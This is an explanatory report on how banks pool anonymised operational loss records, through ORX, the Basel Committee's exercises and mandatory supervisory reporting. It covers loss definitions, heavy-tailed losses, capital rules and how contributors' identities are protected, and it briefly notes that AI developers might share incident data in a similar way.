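# Pooled Operational Loss Databases in Banking, and What They Offer for AI Incident Reporting

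## What is an operational loss, and why would banks pool records of them?

An operational loss is money that a bank loses because of a failure in its processes, staff or systems, or because of an outside event. For example, a clerk might pay the wrong account, or a court might order the bank to compensate customers for a product it should never have sold them. Most of these losses are small and frequent. A few are large enough to threaten the bank, but they are so rare that no single bank has seen enough of them to estimate how often they happen. Since the early 2000s, many banks have therefore exchanged anonymised records of their losses through a loss data consortium, which sets common rules and gives each contributor the others' records in return for its own. The largest consortium is ORX, the Operational Riskdata eXchange Association, which was founded in 2002 and is owned by its members.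 AI developers might adopt a similar arrangement, since their worst incidents are also likely to be rare at any one firm.

The standard definition of operational risk comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes international rules for banks. Its *Definitions and application* (2023) defines operational risk as the risk of loss that arises from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". This includes legal risk, so fines, penalties and private settlements are operational losses. It excludes strategic and reputational risk, so money a bank loses by expanding into the wrong country is not an operational loss.

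### Barings

The standard example of an operational loss is the collapse of Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old. Nick Leeson joined its futures subsidiary in Singapore in 1992 as general manager and head trader. He bet on Japanese shares and bonds without authority and hid the losses in a secret account, while managers in London believed he was earning low-risk profits from price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. The hidden loss passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and stood at £827 million after the collapse on 26 February 1995, according to the official inquiry's figures, which Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, gave to Parliament (Hansard, 1995). Closing the remaining positions brought the loss to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse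 for Bank Supervisors* (1995), and a quarter of the gross loss came on a single day.

Very little of this required complicated finance. Leeson ran both the trading desk and the back office, which processes the paperwork for trades, so he could falsify the records of his own deals. In 1994, Barings' internal auditors recommended separating the two jobs, but the bank failed to do so. Barings' London office also kept sending money to Singapore without checking what it was for. On paper, Barings was lending more than £300 million to clients who had put up about £31 million in collateral, and management did not question it.

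The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* (2023), which contains the capital rules now in force, would count the Barings loss as operational, even though falling Japanese share prices in early 1995 contributed to it. Under these rules, a loss caused by an operational failure is operational even when market prices determine its size. But if a bank already counts a lending loss in its capital calculation for credit risk, the loss stays in that calculation.

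*The Invention of Operational Risk* (Power, 2003) argues that regulators were already building the category as the Basel Committee rethought its 1988 capital rules, and that Barings gave it a ready-made history. Until then, operational risk had been whatever remained once a bank had dealt with credit risk (borrowers who do not repay) and market risk (prices that move the wrong way). In what he calls a non-systematic sample of ten major banks' annual reports, Power found only two banks that mentioned operational risk before 1998. It has since come to account for more than a quarter of financial institutions' regulatory capital, according to *Coming to Terms with Operational Risk* (Afonso, Curti and Mihov, 2019).

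### Seven types of event, and a few very large losses

Banks sort operational losses into seven event types. The table gives an example of each type and its share of events and of money lost, based on loss records that US regulators collected from 23 banks in 2004. The percentages cover losses of $10,000 or more and come from *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (Shevchenko and Peters, 2013). About 4% of the events fell into other categories.

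| Event type | Example | Share of events | Share of money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | A trader conceals unauthorised deals | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| External fraud | A criminal forges a cheque | 39.0% | 5.1% |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | An employee wins a discrimination claim | 7.6% | 1.7% |
| Clients, products and business practices | A bank sells customers an unsuitable investment and has to compensate them | 9.2% | 79.8% |
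| Damage to physical assets | A flood wrecks a branch | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Business disruption and system failures | A software fault halts payments | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Execution, delivery and process management | A clerk enters the wrong amount in a transfer | 35.3% | 9.6% |

Rogue traders made operational risk famous, but their type of loss accounts for under 1% of the money in the table. I would not rely on that figure. Shevchenko and Peters point out that loss collections typically leave out firms that collapsed, so another collapse like that of Barings would probably be missing from the table. A single large loss could also have changed the table's last column substantially. In 2008 Société Générale lost €4.9 billion to unauthorised trades, which is comparable to what all 23 American banks together lost in a year.

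Frequency is the number of losses in a year, and severity is the size of each one. In the American data, external fraud was frequent and mild, at roughly $60,000 per event. Events under clients, products and business practices were about a quarter as common and cost some $4 million each on average. Within that type, about 73 events a year that banks had filed outside the eight standard business lines averaged nearly $80 million each and made up two-thirds of the total dollar losses in the collection.

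Statisticians describe operational losses as heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large ones make up much of the total. The next loss can exceed all the earlier ones combined, whereas measuring one more adult would barely change the average height of a thousand. A long record without large losses is therefore weak evidence that a bank is safe.

Severity also depends on which costs are counted. Gross loss is the loss before any recovery, such as an insurance payment or money that a fraudster returns. Under the Basel Committee's current rules, it includes direct charges, resulting legal fees, repair costs, and provisions for future payments. Without a common rule, figures for the same event can differ. Barings lost £827 million, or £927 million if the cost of closing its positions is included, while Shevchenko and Peters give £1.3 billion.

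### A year that comes once in a thousand

Regulators care about the tail, meaning rare and very large losses, because such losses can exceed a bank's capital. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that the bank does not have to repay, mainly shareholders' money and past profits; most of the rest comes from depositors and lenders. Farag, Harland and Nixon (2013), in *Bank capital and liquidity*, warn against picturing it as cash set aside for emergencies. Losses reduce capital first, and once they exceed it, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent. Barings had capital of about £350 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia thought that the bank might have survived if someone had discovered its loss at the end of 1994, when it was a little over £200 million, but two months later it had no chance.

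A bank covers the losses it can predict through its prices and provisions, and holds capital for unexpected ones. Since capital is expensive, regulators have to decide how bad a year it should cover. Under Basel II, the rules that the Basel Committee issued in 2004, banks that modelled their own operational risk had to hold enough capital to cover the 99.9th percentile annual loss, a yearly total that a bank should expect to exceed once in a thousand years. The Committee used the same level for credit risk. Its *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) concedes that this level "might seem rather high" and defends it partly as protection against errors in banks' estimates. That defence is less convincing for operational risk, because its losses have a heavy tail, and estimates of such a tail get worse at higher percentiles.

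Basel II offered two simple methods that set operational risk capital as a percentage of gross income. It also offered the advanced measurement approach, which let a bank use its own model if its supervisor agreed. This approach gave banks a strong reason to want each other's data, though the Basel Committee has since withdrawn it. The Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019) let banks choose their statistical method but required four inputs.

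The first was internal data, the bank's own loss records, covering at least five years (three for a bank new to the approach). The second was external data on other firms' losses, which could come from public reports or an industry pool. These data had to include the loss amounts and information that would help a bank judge whether a loss was relevant to it, such as the causes or the scale of the business where it happened. The third was scenario analysis, in which experienced managers and risk specialists estimated severe losses that the bank might plausibly suffer. Shevchenko and Peters call this exercise very subjective, though they report that such experts cope well with questions about how often a loss above a given size would occur. The fourth was business environment and internal control factors, which are signs of changing risk that appear before a bank's losses change. For example,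 Leeson's control of his own back office was a sign of risk that no loss record would have contained in 1992.

The bank had to justify the weight it gave each input. The Basel Committee foresaw that loss data alone could give an unreliable estimate of the 99.9th percentile where a business had few recorded losses and a heavy-tailed loss distribution. It allowed banks to give more weight to scenarios and control factors in such cases.

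A bank with ten years of good records, twice the required minimum, has only about a 1% chance of having recorded even one thousand-year loss. If it has recorded one, it cannot tell from its own history whether to expect another in twenty years or in two thousand. Shevchenko and Peters calculated that a bank with ten losses a year, whose sizes follow a common heavy-tailed curve, would need about 100,000 years of annual totals for an estimate accurate to within 10%.

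Pooling gives a bank a longer loss history to work from by adding other banks' records to its own. *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (2020) used ORX records of more than 700,000 events at 74 large banks between 2002 and 2017. If every bank had reported for all sixteen years, the records would cover nearly 1,200 bank-years. That is far more than ten but far fewer than 100,000, and the real gain is smaller because banks differ and a financial crisis hits many of them at once. A bank using the pool still has to fit a curve and extend it beyond any recorded loss, but it can fit the far end of that curve to some severe losses that actually happened.

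Power saw a contradiction in this. The advanced approach was meant to fit capital to the individual bank, but the more a bank relies on other banks' losses, the less its capital reflects its own risks. The objection seems right for routine losses, since a bank has plenty of its own data on them, but weaker for the rarest losses, where it has almost none.

### Single reports, aggregates and pools

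Banks can learn about other firms' losses from several kinds of record, which have different uses. The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), which the government published in full, describes one incident in some 350 pages. A reader can follow how each control failed and work out what to change at their own bank. But a report on one incident cannot show how often such failures happen, because it does not count the banks where a trader also ran the back office and nothing went wrong.

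The American figures in the table are published aggregates. They cover many banks and show how often losses occur, but they don't list individual losses. An average of $4 million could come from thousands of losses near that size or from a few enormous settlements among many trivial losses, and the 99.9th percentile would differ between the two cases.

A pool of event-level records, such as ORX, keeps each loss as a separate entry and gives contributing firms access to the entries. *Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (Laycock, 2011) requires members to submit their records every quarter and lists their uses for the pooled data, which include calculating capital, checking scenarios and deciding what insurance to buy. A member can refit its loss curve when a new loss arrives, or select the losses from businesses like its own. Because the records are so detailed, the pool is largely closed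 to outsiders, and even members see less detail than they submit. They report the country where each loss occurred but see only the region for other members' losses.

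## Who collects banks' losses, and how much have they gathered?

Four kinds of collection hold records of banks' operational losses. Supervisors have run one-off exercises, asking many banks for their records at the same time. Banks have formed consortia such as ORX, which gather new records every quarter. Some supervisors require banks to report losses or incidents regularly, and a few companies compile losses from the news and sell access to them. The largest collection by number of events has more than ten million losses, but most are too small to be of much use for understanding severe ones.

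### The Basel Committee's exercises

To help design a capital charge for operational risk, the Basel Committee asked banks in 2001 for their individual losses from 1998 to 2000. Thirty banks in 11 countries supplied 27,371 losses worth €2.6 billion, according to the Committee's *The Quantitative Impact Study for Operational Risk* (2002). That count excludes about 35,000 small frauds from a single bank, partly because the Committee was unsure how to interpret them. Only six of the 30 banks considered their records complete.

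A second round, in 2002, asked for losses from 2001 alone. According to the Basel Committee's *The 2002 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2003), the Committee wanted them mainly to help it decide what form the advanced measurement approach should take. In total, 89 banks reported 47,269 losses, worth about €7.7 billion across the eight standard business lines. But only 36% of the banks said their data were fully reliable, according to Banque Magazine's *Les enseignements de l'exercice de collecte des pertes en 2002* (2003). Losses in 2001 were also unusual. Damage to physical assets made up 29% of the money lost, largely because of the terrorist attacks of 11 September, compared with about 1% in the next round. Data from a single year cannot show how often a bank should expect such a loss.

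The 2008 round was much larger. The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) covers 121 banks from 17 countries that took part voluntarily. The Committee asked for at least three years of loss data, and 119 banks submitted some. Together they reported 10.6 million losses totalling €59.6 billion.

The average loss was therefore about €5,600, but losses of €20,000 or more, about 1.6% of the events, made up 90% of the total amount. The 20 largest losses came to €17.6 billion, or 29.5% of the total, an average of €880 million each. The Basel Committee also counted losses before recoveries, using only the years in which each bank's record-keeping looked steady. In that count, 41 of some ten million losses were €100 million or more, and they made up about a third of the total amount.

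Few banks could have learned this from their own records, because the median bank had no losses of €10 million or more. Banks used scenario analysis to make up for the missing data. At many banks, scenarios above €10 million outnumbered actual losses of that size by about twenty to one.

The exercise also found large differences between regions. Counting only losses of €20,000 or more, the typical North American bank lost about €387,000 a year per billion euros of assets, while the typical Japanese bank lost about €14,000. In Brazil, lawsuits by employees were a major source of losses. Such differences might come from the quality of banks' controls, national law, or how thoroughly banks keep records, and the loss data alone are not enough to tell which.

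Each national supervisor knew which of its banks had suffered which loss. Before passing the records to the Basel Committee, it replaced the banks' names with codes and deleted comments that might identify them. It also kept the banks' income and capital figures and sent on only ratios, shuffled among the banks in its country. The published report consists mostly of medians and totals, and it gives no median or other percentile based on fewer than four banks. A participating bank could use the report to compare itself with the typical bank in its region, but not to fit a curve to the 41 largest losses.

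American regulators were just as careful with their 2004 exercise, which produced the table of event types in the previous section. The 23 participating banks reported about 1.5 million losses worth $25.9 billion. The Federal Reserve's *Results of the 2004 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2005) reports that the five largest losses made up between 35% and 65% of the total. The regulators gave a wide range because an exact figure might have helped readers identify the banks that suffered those losses.

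The American results also show that the number of events is a poor way to judge a collection. Six banks that recorded losses of any size in most or all of their businesses accounted for 96.3% of the events but only 21.8% of the dollar losses. Nine banks that submitted only losses of $10,000 or more accounted for 1.5% of the events and 74% of the dollar losses.

One-off exercises also go out of date. Most banks in the 2008 round reported losses only up to December 2007 or March 2008, so the results miss nearly all of the financial crisis. To learn what the crisis had cost its competitors, a bank needed a collection that was still running.

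### ORX

Banks had begun to pool data on their losses before ORX existed. The British Bankers' Association, a trade body, ran a database that by 2003 had gathered losses from some 30 international banks for over three years, according to the database's founding chairman (Thirlwell, 2003, *Response to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Consultation Paper (CP3)*). Other pools existed in Europe and North America, and ORX's founders meant to replace some of these with a single global one.

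Their working group first met in mid-2001, and about 40 banks followed its discussions. The trade news site Risk.net reported in *New multi-bank op risk data pooling venture* that over a dozen large banks then planned to set up ORX as a not-for-profit body in Switzerland, which they chose for its privacy and confidentiality laws. Under the plan, a bank could see other banks' losses only in the categories of business, such as trading, for which it had submitted its own.

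ORX is now incorporated in Geneva. Its members own it, so the firms that supply the records also control the body that holds them. This is not true of a regulator's collection or a commercial database.

In its first five years, ORX tripled its membership to 36 institutions and gathered 63,554 events totaling €21.8 billion in losses, according to *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026), which draws on data from 79 banks, reports that the database now holds 1,292,110 events and €674 billion in gross losses. That is about 20 times as many events and 31 times as much money. Much of the growth comes from additional years of data, but membership has also grown.

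The ORX database records about an eighth as many events as the 2008 Basel exercise, but eleven times as much in total losses. ORX has been collecting data for over twenty years, and its members don't report losses below a threshold. Omitting these small losses has very little effect on estimates of severe ones.

The banks' gross losses in 2025 were the lowest in five years. Losses in 2024 were also low, at €13.8 billion against a five-year average of €23.8 billion, according to ORX's *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty*. ORX attributed the 2024 fall largely to fewer problems with conduct and transactions, and took it as a sign that banks were managing operational risk better. This may be right, but rare, very large losses affect the total so much that two low years could easily be luck. The total can also hide opposite trends, as in the 2026 report,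 where the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled even as overall losses fell.

More than 140 financial firms belong to ORX or use its services, but many are not banks, and some do not exchange losses. ORX runs two global exchanges, one for banks and one for insurers, and only members can use them. Even among members, ORX sends its quarterly analysis of insurance losses only to those that submit their own insurance losses, according to its *Insurance operational risk loss data packs 2026* (2026).

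There are also six regional exchanges, which most financial firms can subscribe to without joining the global pool. ORX's *C4 2025 loss data published in Agora* lists new data for Australia, Canada, the Nordic countries, South Africa and the United Kingdom. A regional exchange suits a bank that operates in one country and has little use for data on settlements in American courts. But it has fewer contributors, so it contains fewer of the severe losses that banks join a pool to learn about.

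Outsiders can download a summary of the banking report or buy the full version, which cost £1,500 in 2024, according to ORX's *Annual Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Report* (2024). Both contain analysis of the losses but not the loss records, so an independent researcher who doubts one of ORX's conclusions has no easy way to check it.

### National and insurance pools

Some banks pool losses within a single country. The Italian Banking Association runs DIPO, the Italian database of operational losses. DIPO had 34 member banks when it adopted a new online system from the software company LIST, according to Finextra's *Italian interbank consortium to share operational risk data*. LIST dates its partnership with DIPO to 2008. German banks set up their own pool, DakOR.

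A national pool has a stronger version of the trade-off in ORX's regional exchanges. Its members work under the same laws and courts, and often sell similar products, so one member's loss is more likely to be relevant to another. But 34 banks in one country may go for many years without a loss that would threaten any of them, and a national shock such as a change in consumer law could hit them all at once.

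Insurers also have operational losses, for example from paying the wrong claimant or selling someone an unsuitable pension. The Operational Risk Consortium (ORIC) built up a database of these losses. In *It's all relative*, Selvaggi used it to test ways of adjusting losses for differences between firms, and concluded that insurers needed such adjustments even within a single industry.

ORX later opened its own insurance exchange. Allianz, Axa, Generali, NN, Swiss Re and Unipol had signed up before it was due to start in 2015, as Risk.net reported in *ORX launches insurance loss data sharing service*. Loss pooling had by then spread from banks to insurers, although insurers have similar regulators and many of the same risks.

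### Reports that supervisors require

Firms choose whether to join a consortium, so it has no loss data from those that stay out, but a supervisor can require every firm it oversees to report.

Large US banks report individual operational losses, like those in ORX's records, to the Federal Reserve on a quarterly form, FR Y-14Q. The Federal Reserve uses the data in its stress tests, which estimate how much capital a bank would have left after a severe recession. Its staff know which bank suffered each loss, so they can compare the losses with other information about that bank, such as its profits or examiners' findings. Members of a consortium cannot do this with one another's anonymous records. However, banks that file the form do not get one another's losses in return, so it does not help them estimate their own rare losses.

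Other compulsory schemes count incidents, whether or not they cost the firm much money. In 2024 Italian banks and payment firms reported 188 serious operational or security incidents to their central bank, about 45% more than in 2023, according to Banca d'Italia's *Framework segnaletico di Vigilanza degli incidenti operativi o di sicurezza* (2025). There may have been more incidents, or firms may have reported them more diligently.

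Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has set common rules across the European Union for reporting failures of information and communication technology (ICT) at banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. A firm must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must send a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final one, giving the root cause, within a month after that. Contributors to ORX, by comparison, upload their losses once a quarter. The European deadlines are short because supervisors may need to respond during an incident and warn their counterparts in other countries.

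Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents for 2025, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), the first yearly report under the scheme. About two-thirds caused little or no disruption to customers and transactions. Almost a third began with a failure at another company, such as a technology supplier. Cybersecurity incidents made up 10% of the total, according to *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets supervisor.

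The numbers are hard to compare, even though firms are legally required to report. Banks accounted for more than 60% of the incidents, and payment firms for another 16%. The European Supervisory Authorities warn against concluding that these firms are the weakest, because both groups were used to reporting major incidents, having done so under an earlier law since 2018. Banks also share suppliers, and every affected firm must report the same failure separately, so one fault can produce dozens of reports. One company that publishes market data applied the criteria differently from other firms for much of the year, which raised the count for its whole sector. The authorities also left out about 15% of the incidents firms had notified, because no final report had arrived by the cut-off date.

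The European scheme shows the public and the reporting firms only anonymous totals. It gives firms less detail than a consortium does, even though it covers far more of them.

### Losses in the news

Some losses become public through court cases, regulators' fines or journalism, and several companies compile these into databases. ORX runs one, called ORX News, alongside its confidential exchanges. Its researchers search worldwide for these losses, summarise each and classify it by more than 50 characteristics, including country, business line and event type. Subscribers can read the whole database, and ORX (2026) publishes a list of the five largest losses each month. SAS OpRisk Global Data and Algo FIRST are similar commercial databases.

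These databases do not depend on banks' cooperation. Unlike an anonymous pool, they can name the bank and include an account of what went wrong. They can also include banks that collapsed, such as Barings, which other collections tend to miss. But banks settle many losses quietly, so the losses that reach the news are unrepresentative and tend to be the larger ones.

The table compares the main collections. In the first five rows, firms supply the records themselves, and "individual" means the collector receives each loss or incident as a separate entry, even if it publishes only totals.

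| Collection | Compulsory? | Individual or aggregate? | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel exercises of 2001, 2002 and 2008 | No | Individual, published as aggregates | Supervisors see the records; banks and the public see the aggregates |
| ORX exchanges | No | Individual | Members for the global exchanges, subscribers for the regional ones; the public sees a summary |
| National and insurance pools (DIPO, DakOR, ORIC) | No | Individual | Participating firms |
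| FR Y-14Q | Yes, for large banks in the United States | Individual | The Federal Reserve |
| EU reports of major ICT incidents | Yes | Individual, published as aggregates | Supervisors see the reports; firms and the public see the aggregates |
| News databases (ORX News, SAS OpRisk Global Data, Algo FIRST) | Firms do not report | Individual, with the firm's name | Subscribers |

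## What does a bank report, and how is its identity protected?

Members of ORX submit a record of codes, dates and amounts for every operational loss of €20,000 or more. Before sharing the records with other members, ORX checks them and hides some details that might identify the bank. This hides a bank's identity well when the loss is ordinary, but much less well when the loss is so large that newspapers have reported it, and members most need data on these large losses.

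Laycock's *Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2011) sets out the rules in detail. Members can define losses differently in their own systems but must apply ORX's definitions to whatever they submit.

### What counts as one loss

The €20,000 threshold applies to the gross loss. If a fraudster steals €50,000 and an insurer reimburses €45,000, the bank reports the full €50,000 and enters the insurance payment separately. A bank can subtract a recovery only if the money comes back within five business days of the loss entering its accounts. In one of Laycock's examples, a bank overpays two clients by €100,000 and one of them returns €65,000 two days later, so the bank can report a gross loss of €35,000. If all the money had come back that quickly, the event would have been a near miss and the bank would have had nothing to report. The pool therefore contains very little about failures that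 cost nothing, even dangerous ones.

ORX's definition of gross loss leaves out staff overtime, missed business, and the cost of improving the controls that failed. If a cash machine breaks down for a weekend, for example, the bank doesn't count the fees the machine would have earned.

Some losses fall on the boundary between operational risk and other risks. A bank that held Enron shares, for example, does not report the fall in their value after Enron's accounting fraud, because the failure happened outside the bank. Members must review every lending loss above €500,000 for an operational cause, such as a forged loan application. They flag losses that have one to avoid double counting.

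A single failure can lead to thousands of separate payments. ORX asks the bank to trace related losses to their root event, the first event without which none of them would have happened, and to report them as one record. If a criminal gang steals €500 from each of 100 customers by the same method, the bank reports one loss of €50,000, even though each theft is far below the threshold. But if one clerk makes several unrelated mistakes over a year, each mistake is a separate event.

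This rule affects both frequency and severity, because grouping turns many small losses into one large one. Applying it also requires judgement. When hundreds of salespeople mis-sell the same investment, one bank may blame the design of the product and report a single event, while another may blame the salespeople and report hundreds.

A bank can split an event only between business lines, and must then link the records with a shared code. Laycock gives the example of a disease outbreak in Hong Kong that costs a bank €1,155,000 across three businesses and its head office, so the bank submits four linked records. ORX gives members one set of reports that lists the four records separately and another that combines them, so a member can model the outbreak as one event.

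### The fields of a record

Each record has three dates. The date of occurrence is when the event happened or began, the date of discovery is when the bank became aware of it, and the date of recognition is when the bank first entered a loss or provision in its accounts. In one of the standards' examples, a theft takes place on 10 November 2003, the bank notices it on 15 December, and the bank enters the loss in its accounts on 15 January 2004. The bank reports the theft among its losses for the first quarter of 2004.

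The date of occurrence indicates when banks' controls were weak, while the date of recognition shows when the loss reduced profits. Counting losses by date of occurrence makes recent years look safer than they were, because banks have not yet discovered some of those years' failures.

The bank then classifies the loss by business line, event type, product, process and country. The event type describes what happened, not why. The country is where the loss occurred, which may differ from where the bank booked it. If a London office miscalculates the interest on a loan for a project in Chile, the country is the United Kingdom.

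A bank must supply more detail for losses of €10 million or more. It chooses one to three alleged causes, under headings such as staff, processes and internal systems failure. It also gives the jurisdiction, the type of claimant, its own role, and a code for what the standards call environmental volatility. These fields help other members decide whether the loss could happen to them. Laycock concedes that the causes may be a matter of opinion.

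The standards do not require a written account of the event, even for the largest losses. A reader can learn that a €30 million loss involved a systems failure in retail lending, but not which control would have prevented it.

Each member also reports its gross income for each business line every quarter, separately from its loss records. Gross income is the exposure indicator, a measure of activity that lets members compare losses at banks of different sizes. It must cover the same operations as the losses. For example, a bank that does not report its American losses must also leave out its American income, or it would appear safer than it is.

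### An overcharge on 40,000 mortgages

Suppose a Portuguese bank installs new mortgage software on 1 April 2008. Its contracts specify exact interest rates, but the software rounds each rate up to the next tenth of a percentage point. This adds 0.05 percentage points on average, or €100 a year on a loan of €200,000. A customer complains on 11 April 2011. By then, the bank has overcharged 40,000 customers by about €300 each, or €12 million in total.

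The regulator decides that the rounding was an improper practice and tells the bank to repay the money. On 30 September 2011 the bank makes a provision of €12 million. In 2012 it also pays a €2 million fine and €400,000 to outside lawyers, and its insurer reimburses €1 million. The record then looks like this:

| Field | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Date of occurrence | 1 April 2008 | The rounding began |
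| Date of discovery | 11 April 2011 | A customer complained |
| Date of recognition | 30 September 2011 | The bank made its first provision |
| Gross loss | €14.4 million | Repayments, fine and outside lawyers |
| Recovery | €1 million | The insurer's payment |
| Business line | Retail banking | The customers were households |
| Event type | Clients, products and business practices (improper business or market practices) | This was the regulator's allegation |
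| Product | Retail credit | The overcharge was on mortgages |
| Process | Deliver products or services | The bank was administering existing loans |
| Country | Portugal | The loss occurred there |
| Alleged causes | Internal systems failure; processes | The software was wrong, and no check caught it |
| Other large-loss fields | Portuguese law; individual customers; lender; a volatility code | The gross loss exceeds €10 million |

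The bank first reports this loss as €12 million, along with its other losses for the third quarter of 2011. It raises the figure to €14.4 million in a later submission and keeps the same three dates. Neither submission includes the cost of correcting the software. If the bank's retail income is €300 million a quarter, the loss is 1.2% of one year's retail income.

The €12 million counts because the regulator ordered the repayment. Laycock treats an overcharge that a bank simply refunds as a timing error, since the bank's accounts end up as they would have been without the mistake. If this bank had found the fault itself and repaid everyone before any claim or order, it might have had nothing to report. Two banks could therefore run the same faulty software for three years, and only one would appear in the pool.

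The event type is also debatable. Another bank might have classified the rounding as a product flaw or a technology failure. The standards reduce such differences by requiring banks to base a legal dispute's event type on the underlying allegation, but someone still has to interpret the allegation.

### Submitting and checking the records

Members submit data during a two-week window that opens at least six weeks after the end of each quarter. For the first quarter of 2012, the window ran from 21 May to 1 June. Each time, a member sends its whole history again, which for the founders goes back to January 2002. Corrections, such as the €2.4 million that the Portuguese bank added in 2012, reach the pool this way.

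Under the 2011 standards, ORX tested the data before releasing them. For example, it monitored how often banks used "corporate items", a category for losses that belong to head office. A bank might put a loss there to avoid naming the business responsible, so ORX expected each member to keep the category below 10% of its events or gross loss.

ORX did not know which bank had sent each record, but the accounting firm PwC did, acting as an outside custodian. When a record looked wrong, ORX sent the test results to PwC, which contacted the bank and passed the answer back. A working group at ORX then decided whether the data were good enough to release. Each member also took part in a yearly attestation of its data and had to have someone independent review them. The reviewer did not have to be an auditor and could be a colleague from the credit department.

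These checks are better at finding errors than omissions. A test can catch an impossible date or an unlikely code, but it cannot detect a loss the bank never entered. ORX relies largely on the bank's own review to check that no losses are missing.

Members now upload their losses anonymously to ORX's own platform every quarter, and ORX still checks the data before releasing them. ORX does not say on its pages about the service whether an outside firm still relays its questions.

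### What changed in the 2025 edition

ORX announced the main changes in a 2024 presentation, *Advancing operational and non-financial risk data exchange*. Most of the fields would stay the same, so members could still compare new losses with old ones. Banks would also have to classify every new loss under the ORX Reference Taxonomy, a more modern list of event types, and use a matching list of causes for large losses. A bank in both the global exchange and a regional one would upload its data only once. According to ORX's *Setting the standards for reporting operational risk losses across the financial sector* (2025), the September 2025 edition includes the new taxonomy, together with flags for risk themes and industry loss events.

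Flags are useful for risks that span several event types. If criminals hack a bank's supplier and use the stolen details to rob its customers, the event type is external fraud. Flags can record that the event also involved a cyber attack and a third party. ORX introduced them because event types alone do not capture the full cost of such risks. But the flags were optional in the 2024 plan, so a count of flagged losses might be too low.

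More detailed categories help only if banks apply them the same way. Luke Carrivick, ORX's executive director, raised this problem in response to a 2024 proposal from the European Banking Authority (EBA) for a new classification of losses in the European Union. The proposal put deliberate breaches of sanctions and money-laundering rules in a different event type from accidental ones. In a survey of ORX's members, 76% of the EU-regulated banks that responded made no such distinction, and some said they would rarely know whether a breach was deliberate. Carrivick warned that narrow categories could give a false sense of accuracy.

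The final EU taxonomy keeps the seven Basel event types and divides them into 26 narrower categories, according to ORX's *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* (2025). ORX has published a mapping between the EU's list and its own, which should save European banks some of the work of classifying each loss twice.

### How ORX hides the bank

ORX publishes the names of its members, so anyone can see roughly which banks are in the pool. The anonymity rules are meant to stop readers from connecting a particular bank to a particular loss.

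The simplest rule is that other members see only the region where a loss occurred. If only two members did business in a small country and the records named that country, each would know that any loss there that was not its own belonged to the other. Grouping countries into regions increases the number of banks that could have had the loss. ORX also replaces the reference codes that banks use for linked records, in case someone recognises a bank's numbering.

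New members need more protection because they bring years of past losses. If ORX added one bank's history alone, other members could compare the pool before and after and trace every newly added old loss to that bank. ORX therefore adds new histories only in batches from at least four banks. It applies the same rule to histories that come with mergers and acquisitions.

Requiring at least four new banks in each batch helps protect their identities, but the protection is far from complete. If three are European and the fourth is Brazilian, most of the new Latin American losses probably belong to the Brazilian bank. Three of the banks could also isolate the fourth's records by removing their own from the batch. They would have to collude to do this, whereas in a batch of two, either bank could do it alone.

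If ORX deleted a bank's records when the bank left, members could also identify them by looking for what had disappeared. A departing bank therefore has no right to withdraw its data, and ORX can continue to supply them to current members. Deleting the records would also leave sudden gaps in the history and make the data inconsistent over time, according to Laycock.

Researchers outside ORX have worked with a similarly restricted version of the data. *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* used data that gave the bank's size (small, medium or large) but included nothing that linked a loss to a specific bank.

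### What the Basel Committee hid, and what hiding costs

In the Basel Committee's 2008 exercise, national supervisors had much the same role as PwC, since they knew which bank had sent each record but the Committee did not. According to the Committee's confidentiality annex, each supervisor kept the original submissions in a secure environment that only authorised staff could access.

Supervisors also converted all amounts into euros, since a loss in Polish zlotys would almost certainly have come from a Polish bank. Conversion alone is weak protection, because the report lists the exchange rates. A settlement of exactly $10 million becomes €6,327,586, but dividing that by the published dollar rate recovers the original amount. The public never saw the individual records, so only people who already had access to them could do this.

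To protect the identities of individual banks, the Basel Committee combined Australia with Japan in one table on the severity of banks' scenarios. The combined figures may not describe either country accurately, because the two differed greatly on other measures. For example, among banks using the advanced measurement approach, the typical Japanese bank held €87 million of operational risk capital for each loss of €100,000 or more that it suffered in a year, compared with €21 million for the typical Australian bank.

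Protecting banks' identities similarly limits what users can learn from ORX's data. For instance, a bank in Chile that sees only "Latin America" as the location cannot separate Brazil's many employment claims from losses it might suffer itself. A reader who sees ten similar frauds also cannot tell whether they happened at ten banks or at one bank with poor controls, and the lessons would be very different in each case.

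### Recognising a loss from the news

Anonymity works best for small losses. A €60,000 card fraud in North America is one of a great many, and hardly anyone outside the bank knows the exact amount or date. A loss of several billion euros is harder to disguise. ORX lists Société Générale among the members that have belonged for at least ten years. If the pool includes its €4.9 billion loss from 2008, the amount alone would identify the bank, and the other fields (internal fraud, trading, Western Europe, discovered in January 2008) would confirm the match.

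In a sense, ORX has made such matching easier. ORX News entries include the bank's name and follow ORX's data standards, so someone with access to both databases could compare them field by field.

Losses far smaller than €4.9 billion can also stand out. Dividing the Basel exercise's 41 losses of €100 million or more by its five regions and seven event types gives an average of just over one loss per group, even without considering dates. ORX's extra fields for losses above €10 million make the problem worse because they add detail to the records that are already easiest to recognise. Some banks in Carrivick's survey also worried that flagging a loss as misconduct under the EU's proposals could compromise confidentiality.

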